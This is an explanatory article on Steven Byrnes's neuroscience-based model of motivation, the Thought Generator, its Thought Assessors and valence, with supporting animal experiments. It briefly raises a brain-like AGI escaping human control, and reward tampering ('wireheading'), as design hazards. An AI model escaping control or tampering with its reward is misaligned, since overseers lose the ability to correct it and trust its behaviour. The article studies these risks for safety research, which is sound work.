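# The Thought Generator in Steven Byrnes's model of motivation and brain-like AGI

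## What is the Thought Generator?

The Thought Generator is a component of Steven Byrnes's model of how the brain produces motivation and decisions, and corresponds roughly to the cortex. It holds a person's learned picture of the world and, from moment to moment, selects one of the many thoughts the person could have, such as a plan, a memory, a tune to whistle or an intention to stand up. Other circuits then evaluate how good or bad that thought is. If it is good, it stays and can start to control behaviour; otherwise another thought replaces it.

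*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, describes Byrnes as "a physicist turned AI safety researcher". He works at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California. He introduced the Thought Generator in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts that first appeared in early 2022. He has revised the series several times since, and last revised the post that describes the Thought Generator in June 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do everything human intelligence can do, and a brain-like AGI would do it using the same principles of learning and thinking as the human brain. The series does not cover large language models, which Byrnes treats as a profoundly different class of algorithm in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his announcement of a revision.

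Anyone who builds a brain-like AGI will want it to have some motivations, such as being helpful, and to lack others, such as escaping human control. To design it that way, they would need to know where motivations come from in the brain, which Byrnes's model tries to explain. He presents the model as his current belief and says it is not a consensus among neuroscientists.

Byrnes had the idea for this component a little before he named it the Thought Generator. The name does not appear in his 2021 post *Reward Is Not Enough*, and in August of that year he was still calling the component the "plan proposer". The later name fits better because he already regarded a plan as just one kind of thought.

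### The two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part "learns from scratch". A system that learns from scratch has many adjustable parameters, usually assumed to be the strengths of connections between neurons, and these start out random. At first its outputs are useless to the animal and might make it twitch, but learning makes them useful within the animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network with random starting weights fits the definition, and so does any memory that begins empty. The genes still supply the learning algorithms and the layout of the network, among other things, but not the content.

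In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the human brain by volume to what he calls the Learning Subsystem: the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and some smaller areas. The remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits are mostly innate and produce specific reactions, such as goosebumps in the cold or alarm at the edge of a precipice. Byrnes compares them to the parts of a company's software that spell out rules for particular cases. Some of these circuits act on the body directly, while others send training signals that steer what the Learning Subsystem learns. On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a human's run broadly similar algorithms but do different things, mainly because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards, for instance, high social status.

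One example shows why the two subsystems have trouble communicating. An expanding dark shape overhead often means a bird of prey, and mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and makes them run. The visual cortex could not do this job because it learns from scratch. It may well come to represent expanding dark shapes, but the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them, so it cannot wire those neurons to anything. Byrnes thinks this is why visual information goes to both the visual cortex, on the learning side, and the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem on the steering side. The problem is worse for abstract ideas. No innate circuit has direct access to the concepts of debt, popularity or soy sauce, so a thought about any of these has to reach the Steering Subsystem in some simpler form.

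The scheme looks rather like the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which evolution stacked a limbic system and then a neocortex on top of a reptilian core. Byrnes acknowledges the likeness but rejects the evolutionary story. He argues that the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had a simple version of each subsystem, and that both have grown since. The most visible change is in their proportions. The telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of the brain in frogs, 51% in chickens, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. Byrnes takes these figures as a sign that flexible, intelligent behaviour requires a very large Learning Subsystem. The claim that this subsystem learns from scratch is a hypothesis, which he thinks most evolutionary psychologists would probably reject.

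### Actor and model, without the critic

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which behaviour leads to good results. In a chess program, for example, the reward function defines what counts as good, and might give plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. Because this reward arrives only when the game ends, the program also learns a value function, which estimates how well things are likely to turn out from the current position. The critic computes this estimate, and the actor chooses moves. A program may also have a model, which it uses to predict what would follow from a move before making it. Planning is a search through these predictions.

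Byrnes holds that the brain does "model-based" reinforcement learning in a minimal sense. For example, a child who touches a hot stove probably won't do it again, but also comes to think of touching it as bad and uses knowledge of the world to avoid it. In this scheme, the Thought Generator is the actor and the model combined. The critic is a learned predictor in the striatum, a group of structures beneath the cortex. It guesses the valence of each thought, meaning how good or bad the thought is, all things considered. The reward function corresponds to the innate drives of the Steering Subsystem. This scheme fits textbook reinforcement learning only loosely, because textbooks usually let reward depend only on the state of the world and the action taken, while Byrnes thinks that reward in the brain also depends on what the animal is thinking.

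A reader of the post commented that a separate critic is not an obvious design, since the Thought Generator gets feedback anyway. Byrnes replied that the two jobs conflict. The critic estimates how good a course of action is, and the Thought Generator searches for courses of action with high estimates. If the Thought Generator could adjust the critic, the easiest way to succeed would be to make every estimate infinite. This is a form of wireheading, in which a system gets reward by tampering with the reward signal or with the circuits that estimate it. Humans wirehead to some extent, but a theory of the brain has to explain why they do not all do it permanently within minutes of birth. Byrnes's explanation is that the Thought Generator and the critic have separate training signals and update rules.

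The Thought Generator corresponds only roughly to the cortex. Byrnes uses "cortex" in the anatomical sense, which includes the hippocampus as well as the neocortex, and he thinks that certain parts of layer 5 of the cortex act more like Thought Assessors, the learned predictors that score a thought. He has also revised the anatomy over the years. In 2021 he wrote that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus propose plans, and he counted other frontal areas, such as the anterior cingulate cortex, among the assessors. In 2024 he deleted a discussion of the loops between cortex and basal ganglia because most of it was wrong. He has kept the division of labour between a generator and its assessors through these revisions, so it deserves more confidence than the anatomical labels.

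### Constraints and choices

Byrnes describes a thought as a combination of constraints and choices, and each has its own kind of learning behind it.

The constraints come mostly from predictive learning. The cortex continually predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself when a prediction fails. Over the years, this builds the world-model, an enormous web of patterns within patterns. Some correspond to things like "grass" or "standing up", but none are labeled. Every thought, and so every plan, is some configuration of this web. Byrnes places the prediction of sensory input inside the Thought Generator, as its main training signal, rather than in a separate box in the diagram of the model, as one reader suggested. He loosely compares it to predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the initial training of a language model.

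A world-model tied to the senses rules out many thoughts. Someone looking at a desk with no cat on it cannot think that they are seeing a cat there. They can imagine seeing one, but that is a different thought. Likewise, a person sitting in an office in Boston normally cannot think that they are scuba-diving off Madagascar. Other thoughts are impossible because the concepts in them conflict. Byrnes's example is a static, spinning, spherical octagon, which is too contradictory to imagine. He adds that a bad itch makes it hard to think about anything else, a constraint that has little to do with prediction.

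Training perception on reward would work badly. *Reward Is Not Enough* illustrates this with an imaginary camper called Ned. Whenever something bad happens to Ned, a learning rule edits connections all over his brain to make it less likely to happen again. One night in the outback, Ned hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Some of the resulting edits are sensible, such as making camping in the outback less appealing. But he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. A brain like this would drift into wishful thinking. Byrnes concludes that low-level sensory processing learns purely by prediction, without direct reinforcement learning. He makes an exception for some higher-level sensory areas, which seem to have their own reward signal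 for noticing important things, whether good or bad.

These constraints still leave plenty of freedom. The person at the desk can recall a memory, ponder the meaning of life, zone out or get up. In Byrnes's model, reinforcement learning shapes these choices. Valence is the teaching signal, and over a lifetime the Thought Generator gets better at producing thoughts with positive valence. Wanting a cat doesn't make one appear on the desk, but it can keep a person thinking about cats and eventually lead them to get one. Byrnes calls the split between constraints and choices somewhat oversimplified.

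### Inputs and outputs

The Thought Generator receives sensory signals, neuromodulators, and control signals. Neuromodulators are chemicals that, in this model, change the settings of the learning algorithm. Valence, the most important control signal, has a slow effect on learning and an immediate effect on thought. When it is strongly negative, the cortex drops the current thought and comes up with a different one. Byrnes calls this a "re-roll", as in throwing dice again.

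Some of the Thought Generator's outputs are outputs in the ordinary sense, such as commands to skeletal muscles. The rest are internal signals that wouldn't normally be called outputs, but that other circuits can read. These include latent variables, which are signals in the world-model that stand for learned concepts. For example, an adult's world-model contains a pattern of latent variables for kittens shivering in the cold rain. A Thought Assessor can use any signal it receives from the cortex to make predictions, and the one that predicts crying has learned over years of experience to associate this pattern with tears, because it often comes shortly before them.

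The kitten neurons therefore help a person recognise a picture of kittens in the rain and reason about what will happen to them. They also let the person cry on purpose by imagining the scene. Salivation can be controlled in a similar way. Most people can't salivate at will as directly as they can wiggle a thumb, but they can choose to think about biting into a very salty cracker, and the thought makes them salivate.

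### One thought at a time

Byrnes uses "thought" to mean whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment. He thinks that developed thoughts must occur one at a time, because each is a pattern spread over nearly the whole cortex. The thoughts of going to the café and going to the gym are different patterns of activity in the same pools of neurons, so they would interfere if both were present at once. Someone torn between the two has to think of one and then the other.

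Byrnes compares the Thought Generator to a Hopfield network, a simple artificial neural network that works as a memory. Each unit connects to every other unit and switches on or off depending on the weighted sum of their signals. The connection strengths store memories as stable states, which are patterns of activity that stop changing once the network reaches them. Given part of a stored pattern, the network tends to settle into the whole pattern. It may store a dozen memories, but it can recall only one at a time because they all use the same units.

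Byrnes gives a hypothetical example of how such a sequence of thoughts could settle a decision. A small fish swimming home to its cave comes to a fork in the kelp. Its current thought is, in effect, that it is swimming left to the cave. Seeing the path on the right, which leads to a reef where it often feeds, brings up a new thought, that it is swimming right to the reef. If the new thought's valence compares badly with that of the previous thought, the new thought disappears, the cave thought returns, and the fish continues left, perhaps with a very slight twitch to the right. If it compares well, the new thought grows stronger and takes control of the muscles, and the fish turns towards the reef. Recordings from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze suggest that real animals do something similar.

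The model also includes comparison in parallel. In lampreys, each region of the pallium, their counterpart of the cortex, has a loop through its own part of the striatum, with one loop for tracking prey and another for fleeing predators. The striatum blocks all of these behaviours by default and releases one when the signal for it is strong enough. Byrnes accepts that this kind of competition occurs while a single thought is forming. He speculates that the comparison of successive thoughts originated in something like the way bacteria swim. A bacterium moves in a straight line and occasionally tumbles into a random new direction, less often when its surroundings are improving and more often when they are getting worse. If learned thoughts replace the random directions, and a trained prediction replaces the crude sense of better or worse, the result resembles the fish at the fork.

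This combination of parallel and sequential comparison puzzled one reader, who asked in the comments how several candidates, or "proto-thoughts", can compete side by side if thoughts exclude one another because they share neurons. The reader also asked whether the fish was really thinking of the reef or whether Byrnes was describing the machinery that selects its thoughts. Byrnes replied that one could reserve "thought" for a stable state and use "proto-thought" for weak, disjointed activity that might or might not grow into one. His own definition covers both, so a thought might at some moment be 95% stable state and 5% weak activity. Weak activity avoids the conflict because it can stay inside a tiny patch of cortex. Over about a tenth of a second, it may spread and displace the previous state. Byrnes allowed that a local pool of neurons can explore more than one possibility at once, but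 said it does not get far before it has to settle on one. The fish's idea of the reef, he said, was a full thought that lasted for maybe a quarter of a second, and he reworded the passage to make that clearer.

The same reader asked about the black border around a laptop screen, which is in view but unattended. Byrnes counts it as part of the thought, so a thought in this sense includes more than what a person is attending to. The border occupies only a small part of the cortex, but Thought Assessors can still use it. It also has to be compatible with what the rest of the cortex is doing, so if the border had looked unusual, the reader would have noticed something wrong.

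This definition is so broad that it is trivially true that the cortex has one thought at a time, since whatever it is doing counts as one thought. Byrnes's narrower, more substantial claim is that two stable states cannot share most of the cortex, so a choice between two developed plans has to happen over time. He supports this mainly with the network analogy and with introspection, which he considers enough to make the point obvious.

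## How is a thought judged, and how does a desire become a plan?

A person who thinks first of the gym and then of the café usually ends up going to one of them, so something in the brain must rate the two thoughts. Byrnes describes the rating as a cycle:

1. The Thought Generator settles on a thought, such as "I'm going to eat this candy".
2. The Thought Assessors read the thought, and each guesses one signal of the Steering Subsystem. One guesses whether a sweet taste is coming, another guesses salivation and another guesses valence. Together, these guesses form the scorecard.
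3. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with information of its own, such as pain and hunger. It then issues the actual valence, along with hormones and other bodily reactions.
4. If the actual valence is positive, the thought stays, can start to control the muscles and brings up follow-up thoughts. If it is negative, the Thought Generator drops the thought and produces another.
5. Both learned parts update. The Thought Assessors move their guesses closer to the signals that the Steering Subsystem issued, and the Thought Generator gets better at producing thoughts with positive valence.

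The numbering is only for explanation, because in the model all the components run at the same time.

The cycle contains two kinds of valence. The valence guess is learned, comes from a Thought Assessor in the striatum, and is one entry on the scorecard. The actual valence comes from the Steering Subsystem, and it alone determines whether the thought is kept. The two often match because the Steering Subsystem often just copies the guess.

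### The scorecard

The Steering Subsystem needs a scorecard because its innate circuits cannot read learned concepts such as cake. But the genome can set up a predictor for sweet tastes and connect its output to the right circuits. The predictor then has to learn which thoughts tend to come before something sweet.

One reader asked Byrnes whether the scorecard is learned or innate, because a learned scorecard seemed useless at birth and an innate one seemed unable to read learned concepts. Byrnes replied that the categories are innate and the scores are learned. For instance, everyone has a predictor for goosebumps, but nobody has one for debt. He compared the scorecard to a school report card, on which every student gets grades for math and English. The math grades come from a teaching assistant who starts by assigning them at random and improves because a professor corrects the worst mistakes.

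The professor in this comparison is the Steering Subsystem, which can be useful from the start because it only has to supply the right answer in hindsight. When an animal gets an electric shock, an innate circuit can detect the shock and then correct the Thought Assessor that should have predicted freezing in fear a moment earlier. Byrnes thinks there are hundreds of Thought Assessors, perhaps thousands, although most of the striatum works on only a few of them, mainly the valence guess.

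### Deferring and overriding

Suppose someone downstairs feels cold and thinks of putting on a cozy sweater that is upstairs. The walk takes thirty seconds, and nothing pleasant happens along the way, so the Steering Subsystem has no independent evidence that the plan is a good one. In what Byrnes calls defer-to-predictor mode, it copies the positive valence guess, and the person keeps walking. Once the sweater is on, the Steering Subsystem switches to override mode, in which innate circuits respond to the warmth and soft fabric and set the valence regardless of the guess.

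Each signal has its own mode, so the Steering Subsystem can defer on valence while it overrides on goosebumps. In reply to a reader's question, Byrnes agreed that, within the limits of the model, basically all the information that decides which thoughts survive comes from the Thought Assessors while the Steering Subsystem defers on valence. For most of the walk upstairs, then, innate drives influence the choice only through what the Thought Assessors learned from them in the past.

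The Steering Subsystem can override the valence guess based on its own sensory processing or other entries on the scorecard. Its sensory processing can detect pain, a taste or a slithering snake. The other scorecard entries matter when, for example, a salt-starved rat expects to taste salt but the valence guess is still negative.

The valence guess can be positive at the foot of the stairs even though a Thought Assessor only learns to predict a signal a fraction of a second ahead (Byrnes uses 0.3 seconds as an example). Several readers could not see how this would produce foresight, which depends on what counts as the correct guess. In override mode, the correct guess is the value that the innate circuits set. In defer-to-predictor mode, it is whatever the Thought Assessor itself guesses a moment later, on the assumption that later guesses use better information. With enough experience, the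 guess comes to anticipate the next override, even one that is many minutes away.

This resembles temporal difference learning, a standard method in AI that corrects each prediction using the one that follows it. In textbook versions, knowledge of the outcome moves back by one time step per attempt. At 0.3 seconds per step, a person would need to take about ten million vacations before they could plan one a month ahead. Byrnes answers that some concepts stay active for the whole period. For example, the idea of getting the sweater is active from the foot of the stairs to the moment the person puts the sweater on. A correction at the end changes the response to that idea, so one experience can be enough to change the guess at the beginning too.

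He also departs from the textbooks, which usually define value as the sum of all future rewards, with distant ones counting for less. His valence guess instead approximates the next override. His evidence is everyday experience. A stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for twenty, and five minutes later he wouldn't remember which was which. He thinks the brain's rule is closer to his version than to the sum but probably matches neither exactly, and that little else in the model depends on the difference.

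Overrides can also occur when nothing happens. The psychiatrist David Burns says he lost his fear of heights in high school, when a drama teacher had him stand on top of a twelve-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then it suddenly disappeared for good. In Byrnes's interpretation, the view from the ladder stayed the same, so the Thought Assessors for fear kept producing the same prediction. Eventually an innate circuit that limits long, uneventful alarms overrode them and returned his heart rate to normal. The Thought Assessors learned from the resulting error signal. The story fits the model well, but it is one man's recollection, and Byrnes offers it only as a possible example.

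### A numerical example

Byrnes doubts that the brain switches cleanly between the two modes. He suspects that it can defer partially, for example by taking a weighted average. The formula below is a simplified illustration of that idea, not Byrnes's own, and its numbers are invented.

actual valence = (1 − w) × valence guess + w × innate estimate

The innate estimate is the value the Steering Subsystem would assign by itself, and the weight w is how much that estimate counts. If w is 0, the Steering Subsystem defers completely, and if w is 1, it overrides completely.

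A person who loves cake but feels nauseous might have a valence guess of +0.5 for cake and an innate estimate of −0.9 for eating. For simplicity, the valence guess is the same whether they think of eating cake now or ordering one for next week. The innate estimate gets a large weight for the first thought, which clearly leads to eating, and a smaller weight for the second, which is only weakly associated with eating.

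| Thought | w | Calculation | Actual valence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat cake now | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.9) | −0.20 | Dropped |
| Order cake for next week | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.9) | +0.22 | Kept |

With these numbers, a thought survives as long as w is below about 0.36. The valence guess then moves part of the way towards the actual valence. With a learning rate of 0.1, the guess for eating cake changes by 0.1 × (−0.20 − 0.50) = −0.07, from 0.50 to 0.43. A real Thought Assessor also has access to the feeling of nausea, so it could learn that cake is bad when one is nauseous and leave its guess for other days mostly unchanged.

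Byrnes gives no numbers in his story of the nauseous cake buyer. Calling the bakery feels slightly disgusting to the buyer, even though they know the nausea will be gone by next week. The valence guess may be strong enough to outweigh the disgust. The buyer may also think of themselves as a sensible person with foresight, which is a different thought with a different scorecard and may get a higher valence.

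### From the first bite to the plan

Byrnes's main example of how a desire forms is his own wish for another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. He had first tasted it two years earlier. Before that, he would have sincerely said that the cake would be very good, but his Thought Assessors predicted only a mild reaction.

One copy of the taste signals reached the cortex and became part of his world-model. The other reached the medulla, in the brainstem, where innate circuits responded with salivation, hormones and a change in heart rate. The reaction was much stronger than the Thought Assessors had predicted, so the Steering Subsystem sent them a correction. From then on, the Thought Assessors predicted strong bodily reactions and positive valence when he thought of eating prinsesstårta.

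This step, which Byrnes calls credit assignment, attaches valence and bodily reactions to the concepts active in the current thought. He already had an innate response to certain tastes, and the bite added a learned response to the concept of a particular cake. That concept can come up anywhere, including in a plan. Credit assignment can also attach valence to the wrong concept, which matters for AGI design.

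Two years later, the cake comes to mind again, at first as an idle wish. Then he considers how he might get a slice, settles on a plan and carries it out. Byrnes describes these thoughts as increasingly "real" and says that valence rises along the way. The Thought Assessors learned the pattern early in life from other things he wanted. An idle thought about something often comes just before brainstorming about how to get it, which often comes before a workable plan, which often comes before the thing itself. So once the cake seems good, every thought in the series seems at least a little good, and those closer to the real cake seem better. Valence therefore goes up when his thoughts move from wish towards action, so the new thought tends to stay, and goes down when they move back. Byrnes admits he has no rigorous model of this process and relies partly on intuition.

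Most of the bodily predictions matter little until the fork approaches the eater's mouth. Byrnes argues that rodents seem to use valence alone for decisions whose consequences are more than a few seconds away. In humans, other Thought Assessors also have some influence on long-term plans, as the nauseous caller's disgust shows.

### Daydreams and dull plans

In an earlier version of this account, a thought was more "real" if it activated the concept of eating cake more strongly. Byrnes loosely compared this activation to the probability of actually eating the cake. A reader, Eli Tyre, objected that stronger activation doesn't always mean higher probability. Vividly imagining the cake probably activates the concept far more than looking up an ATM on a map in order to get cash, buy eggs and milk, and bake one, but looking up the ATM is more likely to lead to eating cake. If activation determined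 valence, daydreams should therefore have higher valence than dull plans.

Byrnes replied that the cortex must contain some signals that distinguish plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart. The Thought Assessor for valence would learn very early that these signals help predict good outcomes. Fantasies would keep some positive valence because they sometimes lead to plans and because imagining something pleasant can be rewarding in itself. In January 2026 he rewrote the passage to leave open what makes a thought "real". He now considers the earlier version dubious, though he still thinks strength of activation is probably part of the answer. The new version avoids the objection but is harder to test, because nobody has identified the signals it relies on.

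*Human preferences as RL critic values* raises the same problem for abstract values such as freedom. If the thought of freedom triggers a reward, a brain could reward itself all day by thinking about it. The post concludes that the critic has to distinguish imagining freedom from making a plan that would bring it about, and that a critic would probably learn this fairly easily.

Another reader asked why people don't jump from thoughts of cake to equally pleasant but unrelated thoughts, such as lying under a weighted blanket, which would keep them from ever finishing anything. Byrnes answered that much of the blanket's pleasure comes from getting under it. He said the mind wanders after that, so the thought of being there has little valence.

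People can interrupt a plan and return to it later. Byrnes thinks this requires the brain to sometimes switch off learning. If an alarm goes off while someone is considering a step in a math problem, the valence of the next thought doesn't show whether the step was a good idea, so the valence guess shouldn't change.

A more basic objection is that ordering a cake for next week may involve hardly any planning. One critic argues that people mostly copy such behaviour from others, and doubts that a brain could learn the link between an order and a cake that arrives a week later. Concepts that stay active over long periods help explain how a brain could learn that link, but they don't show that the person worked out the plan themselves. The cycle fits either case, because a copied plan also needs positive valence to be kept.

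### Why the generator cannot train its own judge

A Thought Generator that could adjust its own Thought Assessors would wirehead. A person with such a brain could feel as good about sitting in a chair as about eating cake, and would have no reason to call the bakery or even to eat.

The Thought Assessors avoid this because they are trained to be accurate, and their training corrects guesses that are too high as well as those that are too low. In the numerical example, the valence guess for eating cake fell after the Steering Subsystem issued a lower value, even though a higher guess might have kept the thought going. People have no direct control over this process and can influence the scorecard only by thinking about something else.

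In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes connects this arrangement to a distinction that the AI safety researcher Abram Demski draws between two parts of a system. The "instrumental" part learns to get reward, and the "epistemic" part does not, so that it avoids wishful thinking. As a further safeguard, Byrnes adds, the hypothalamus and brainstem do more or less no learning. They calculate the reward, so if they learned to maximise it, they could calculate a higher number.

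Separate training signals also help when two parts of the brain have conflicting jobs. A young songbird has to learn its song and decide how much time to spend practising. The part of its brain that controls the notes should get more reward when the song sounds better. The part that chooses between practising and looking for food should find practice more rewarding when the song sounds worse, because that is when the bird needs it most. No simple reward signal can do both jobs, and Byrnes says songbirds evolved two signals for this reason.

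One drawback of the separation is that a person cannot simply overrule a judgement they know to be wrong. Byrnes describes a narrow footbridge over a ravine. He knows the bridge is safe, but his brainstem reacts with alarm, so he turns around and misses the rest of the walk. The separation also does not rule out self-reward completely. Someone alone in bed can think of something funny and laugh, and the laughter causes a positive override even though nothing has happened outside their head.

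### When nearly every thought seems good or bad

In the last post of his 2023 series on valence, *[Valence series] 5. “Valence Disorders” in Mental Health & Personality*, Byrnes conjectures that if almost every thought were judged negatively, the result would look like depression, and if almost every thought were judged positively, it would look like mania. He calls the post "pretty speculative" and says he is very far from an expert on mental health.

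If valence had a strong negative bias, the thought of getting out of bed would seem bad and disappear before the person moved. Very appealing thoughts, such as scratching an itchy bug bite, could still lead to action. In the numerical example, lowering every valence by 0.3 would turn the +0.22 for ordering a cake into −0.08, and the person would not order it. The person might still get out of bed by concentrating on the benefits and ignoring the unpleasant parts until the thought became barely positive. Byrnes suggests that this is what people mean when they say they can do something only with great effort.

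With a strong positive bias, almost any plan that came to mind would seem excellent, and the person would act on it. This would explain the impulsiveness, poor judgement and high energy of mania. Byrnes does not think the bias explains the psychosis that often comes with mania. Psychosis also occurs in schizophrenia without unusually positive valence, and wanting to see something does not normally make a person see it. He suspects that mania and psychosis are chemically related, since both involve dopamine.

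## What evidence is there that the brain works this way?

Byrnes supports much of his model with introspection and everyday examples. Some experiments are also relevant, although the researchers were not testing his model. In the most directly relevant ones, researchers recorded brain activity in animals as they chose between two options.

### Rats at a junction

Byrnes bases his example of the fish at the fork partly on recordings from the hippocampus of rats in mazes, which the neuroscientists Adam Johnson and David Redish published in 2007. Johnson's doctoral dissertation, *On the use of cognitive maps* (2008), describes the same experiments. Six rats ran a maze with four T-junctions in a row, and in each of the 21 sessions only one side had food. In a maze with one junction, two rats learned over 15 sessions to turn left or right depending on a tone.

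A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular spot, so researchers can estimate the rat's position from the cells that are firing. At junctions, the estimate sometimes moved ahead of the rat, down one arm of the maze and then the other. This tended to happen when the rat paused and looked back and forth. Johnson found that the cells firing away from the rat's actual position together traced coherent paths, so their firing wasn't just noise. How often this happened depended on the task and on the rat's experience.

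Later recordings show a faster and more regular alternation. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found that activity switched between two upcoming paths at 8 Hz, with one path per cycle. Each path was therefore represented for about an eighth of a second at a time, half as long as Byrnes's guess for the fish's thought of the reef. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths* adds that the alternation grew stronger as the rats approached the junction, but did not appear to directly control which path they chose.

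These results support the claim that a rat's brain represents its options one after another, but they are weaker evidence that it compares them the way Byrnes describes. If valence determined when one thought replaces another, the timing of the switches should depend on how good the options are. A steady rhythm suggests that something else drives the switching, although valence could still determine which path the rat chooses after several cycles.

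Recordings from two regions at once further complicate Byrnes's claim that developed thoughts exclude one another. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, nine rats learned to alternate between the left and right arms of a W-shaped maze. Fast sequences of activity in the hippocampus represented both arms, while coordinated sequences in the prefrontal cortex predicted the arm the rat was about to take. Byrnes counts both regions as cortex, so he could describe the combined activity as one thought, such as "going left, though right is possible", but his claim would then rule out fewer patterns of brain activity.

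### A model that proposes and rejects plans

Byrnes also cites a computer model in support of sequential comparison. *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making* (Herd, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) describes a network of 975 simulated units, in which one part of the cortex proposes a plan and another predicts its outcome. The basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, then accept or reject the plan. After a rejection, the units that represented the plan become less active, which lets a different plan take over. The network can evaluate up to five plans within its time limit.

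Herd and colleagues gave the network ten situations, five plans and four goals, and rewarded it when the outcome of its plan matched its current goal. After training, it chose the best plan 95.9% of the time for combinations of situation and goal it had practised, but only 47.7% of the time for new combinations. A version that drew its plans at random reached 92.0% on the new combinations.

The full network did worse because its proposer had become too reliable. During training, the first plan was usually right, so the basal ganglia learned to accept whatever came first. Herd and colleagues think habits may form this way. If the same happened in Byrnes's model, a better Thought Generator would lead to less careful judgement of unfamiliar plans.

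The network supports only part of Byrnes's model. Its basal ganglia accept or reject plans based on past rewards, and no innate circuit can overrule those decisions at the moment of choice. The network shows that proposing and rejecting plans one at a time can work, but it doesn't show that brains work this way.

Herd and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys' brains as evidence. In 2016, Rich and Wallis recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes that represents value, while monkeys chose between two options. The activity alternated between the options, representing one strongly and the other only weakly. In 2018, Hunt and colleagues found that neurons in the same area tracked the value of whichever option the monkey was attending to. Herd and colleagues' network produces similar value signals, which they call "not surprising" because they designed it to consider one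 plan at a time. The monkey data are therefore better evidence than the network's similarity to them. However, the alternation that Hunt and colleagues found followed the monkey's gaze, so it may partly reflect where the monkey was looking.

### The case for parallel competition

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that most animal data fit the view that brains evaluate several options in parallel. All the earlier computational models of the basal ganglia they know of also work this way. In one of the best known, the GPR model (Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, 2001), possible actions compete at the same time, and the basal ganglia hold back all but the winner. *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain* (Humphries and Gurney, 2021) traces its influence on models still appearing twenty years later.

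Two newer papers also study the circuits linking cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. *Competing neural representations of choice shape evidence accumulation in humans* uses networks of spiking neurons to study how competition in these circuits affects the build-up of evidence for a choice. Yu, Verstynen and Rubin (2025), in *How the dynamic interplay of cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic pathways shapes the time course*, examine how pathways in the circuits affect how long an animal deliberates before committing to a choice.

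*The Motor System at the heart of Decision-Making and Action Execution* (2023) extends the parallel view to the areas that control movement. In this view, motor areas continually prepare the actions that the surroundings allow, and the decision emerges there and elsewhere at the same time. In the traditional account, other areas make the decision and then pass it to the motor system to carry out.

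Byrnes accepts parallel competition while a single thought is forming, so evidence that two half-prepared movements compete does not refute him. To refute him, researchers would have to find two fully developed plans coexisting across much of the cortex for some time. Recordings from one or two small regions cannot show whether this happens.

Byrnes also disagrees with Herd and colleagues about how common sequential comparison is. Herd and colleagues expect it mainly in complex, unfamiliar decisions that take a second or more, and think parallel competition probably explains well-practised tasks, including most laboratory tasks for animals. Byrnes thinks all vertebrates compare thoughts in sequence. The alternation in rats gives his view some support, but it would be stronger evidence if it had affected the rats' choices.

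### The Dead Sea salt experiment

The best experimental evidence for an innate override comes from a 2013 rat experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. They taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea would soon follow in their mouths. The rats found the water disgusting and learned to avoid the lever. Robinson and Berridge then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and gnawed on it, though they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium.

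A learning system that stores only the value of the lever could not do this. The rats had had only bad experiences with the lever, so such a system would have needed a good one to change its estimate. They also could not have learned that salt is good for an animal short of sodium, because they had never been short of it before. Something innate must have combined the state of their bodies with what they had learned about the lever.

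In Byrnes's model, this is an override. The Steering Subsystem detects the lack of sodium and, because the scorecard predicts salt, replaces the negative valence guess with a positive valence. The explanation works only if the scorecard has more than one entry, since valence alone carries no information about salt.

The experiment doesn't show where in the brain this happens. Robinson and Berridge found signs of increased activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and in several areas beneath the cortex. The new value might therefore come from the hypothalamus and brainstem, as Byrnes thinks, or the cortex might help to compute it. The lever was right in front of the rats, so the experiment provides little evidence about plans. It also didn't test whether the cortex produces one thought at a time.

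Other experiments seem to conflict with the salt experiment. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food often keep pressing at the old rate when their hunger changes, until they have tasted the food at their new level of hunger. Psychologists call this incentive learning. Byrnes reconciles the results by saying that a rat's other Thought Assessors affect its choices only when the outcome is a few seconds away. In the salt experiment, the lever's appearance meant that salt was about to arrive, while a rat that presses a lever for food may still have to walk over and collect it. His explanation fits both results, but he already knew them when he proposed it.

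### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Byrnes's claim that the cortex starts with random connections is more controversial than the existence of overrides. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives what he calls a "caricatured" account of where researchers stand. He counts Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, and Jeff Hawkins, who writes about an "old brain" and a "new brain", on his side. He expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, and from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. He is inferring what most of these people would probably say about his hypothesis.

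O'Reilly has explicitly endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. In *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, he also writes that our cognitive functions emerge over years of experience-driven learning in the neocortex, although that could be true even if the neocortex did not start out random. He coauthored the model by Herd and colleagues, so his support for Byrnes is not independent of theirs.

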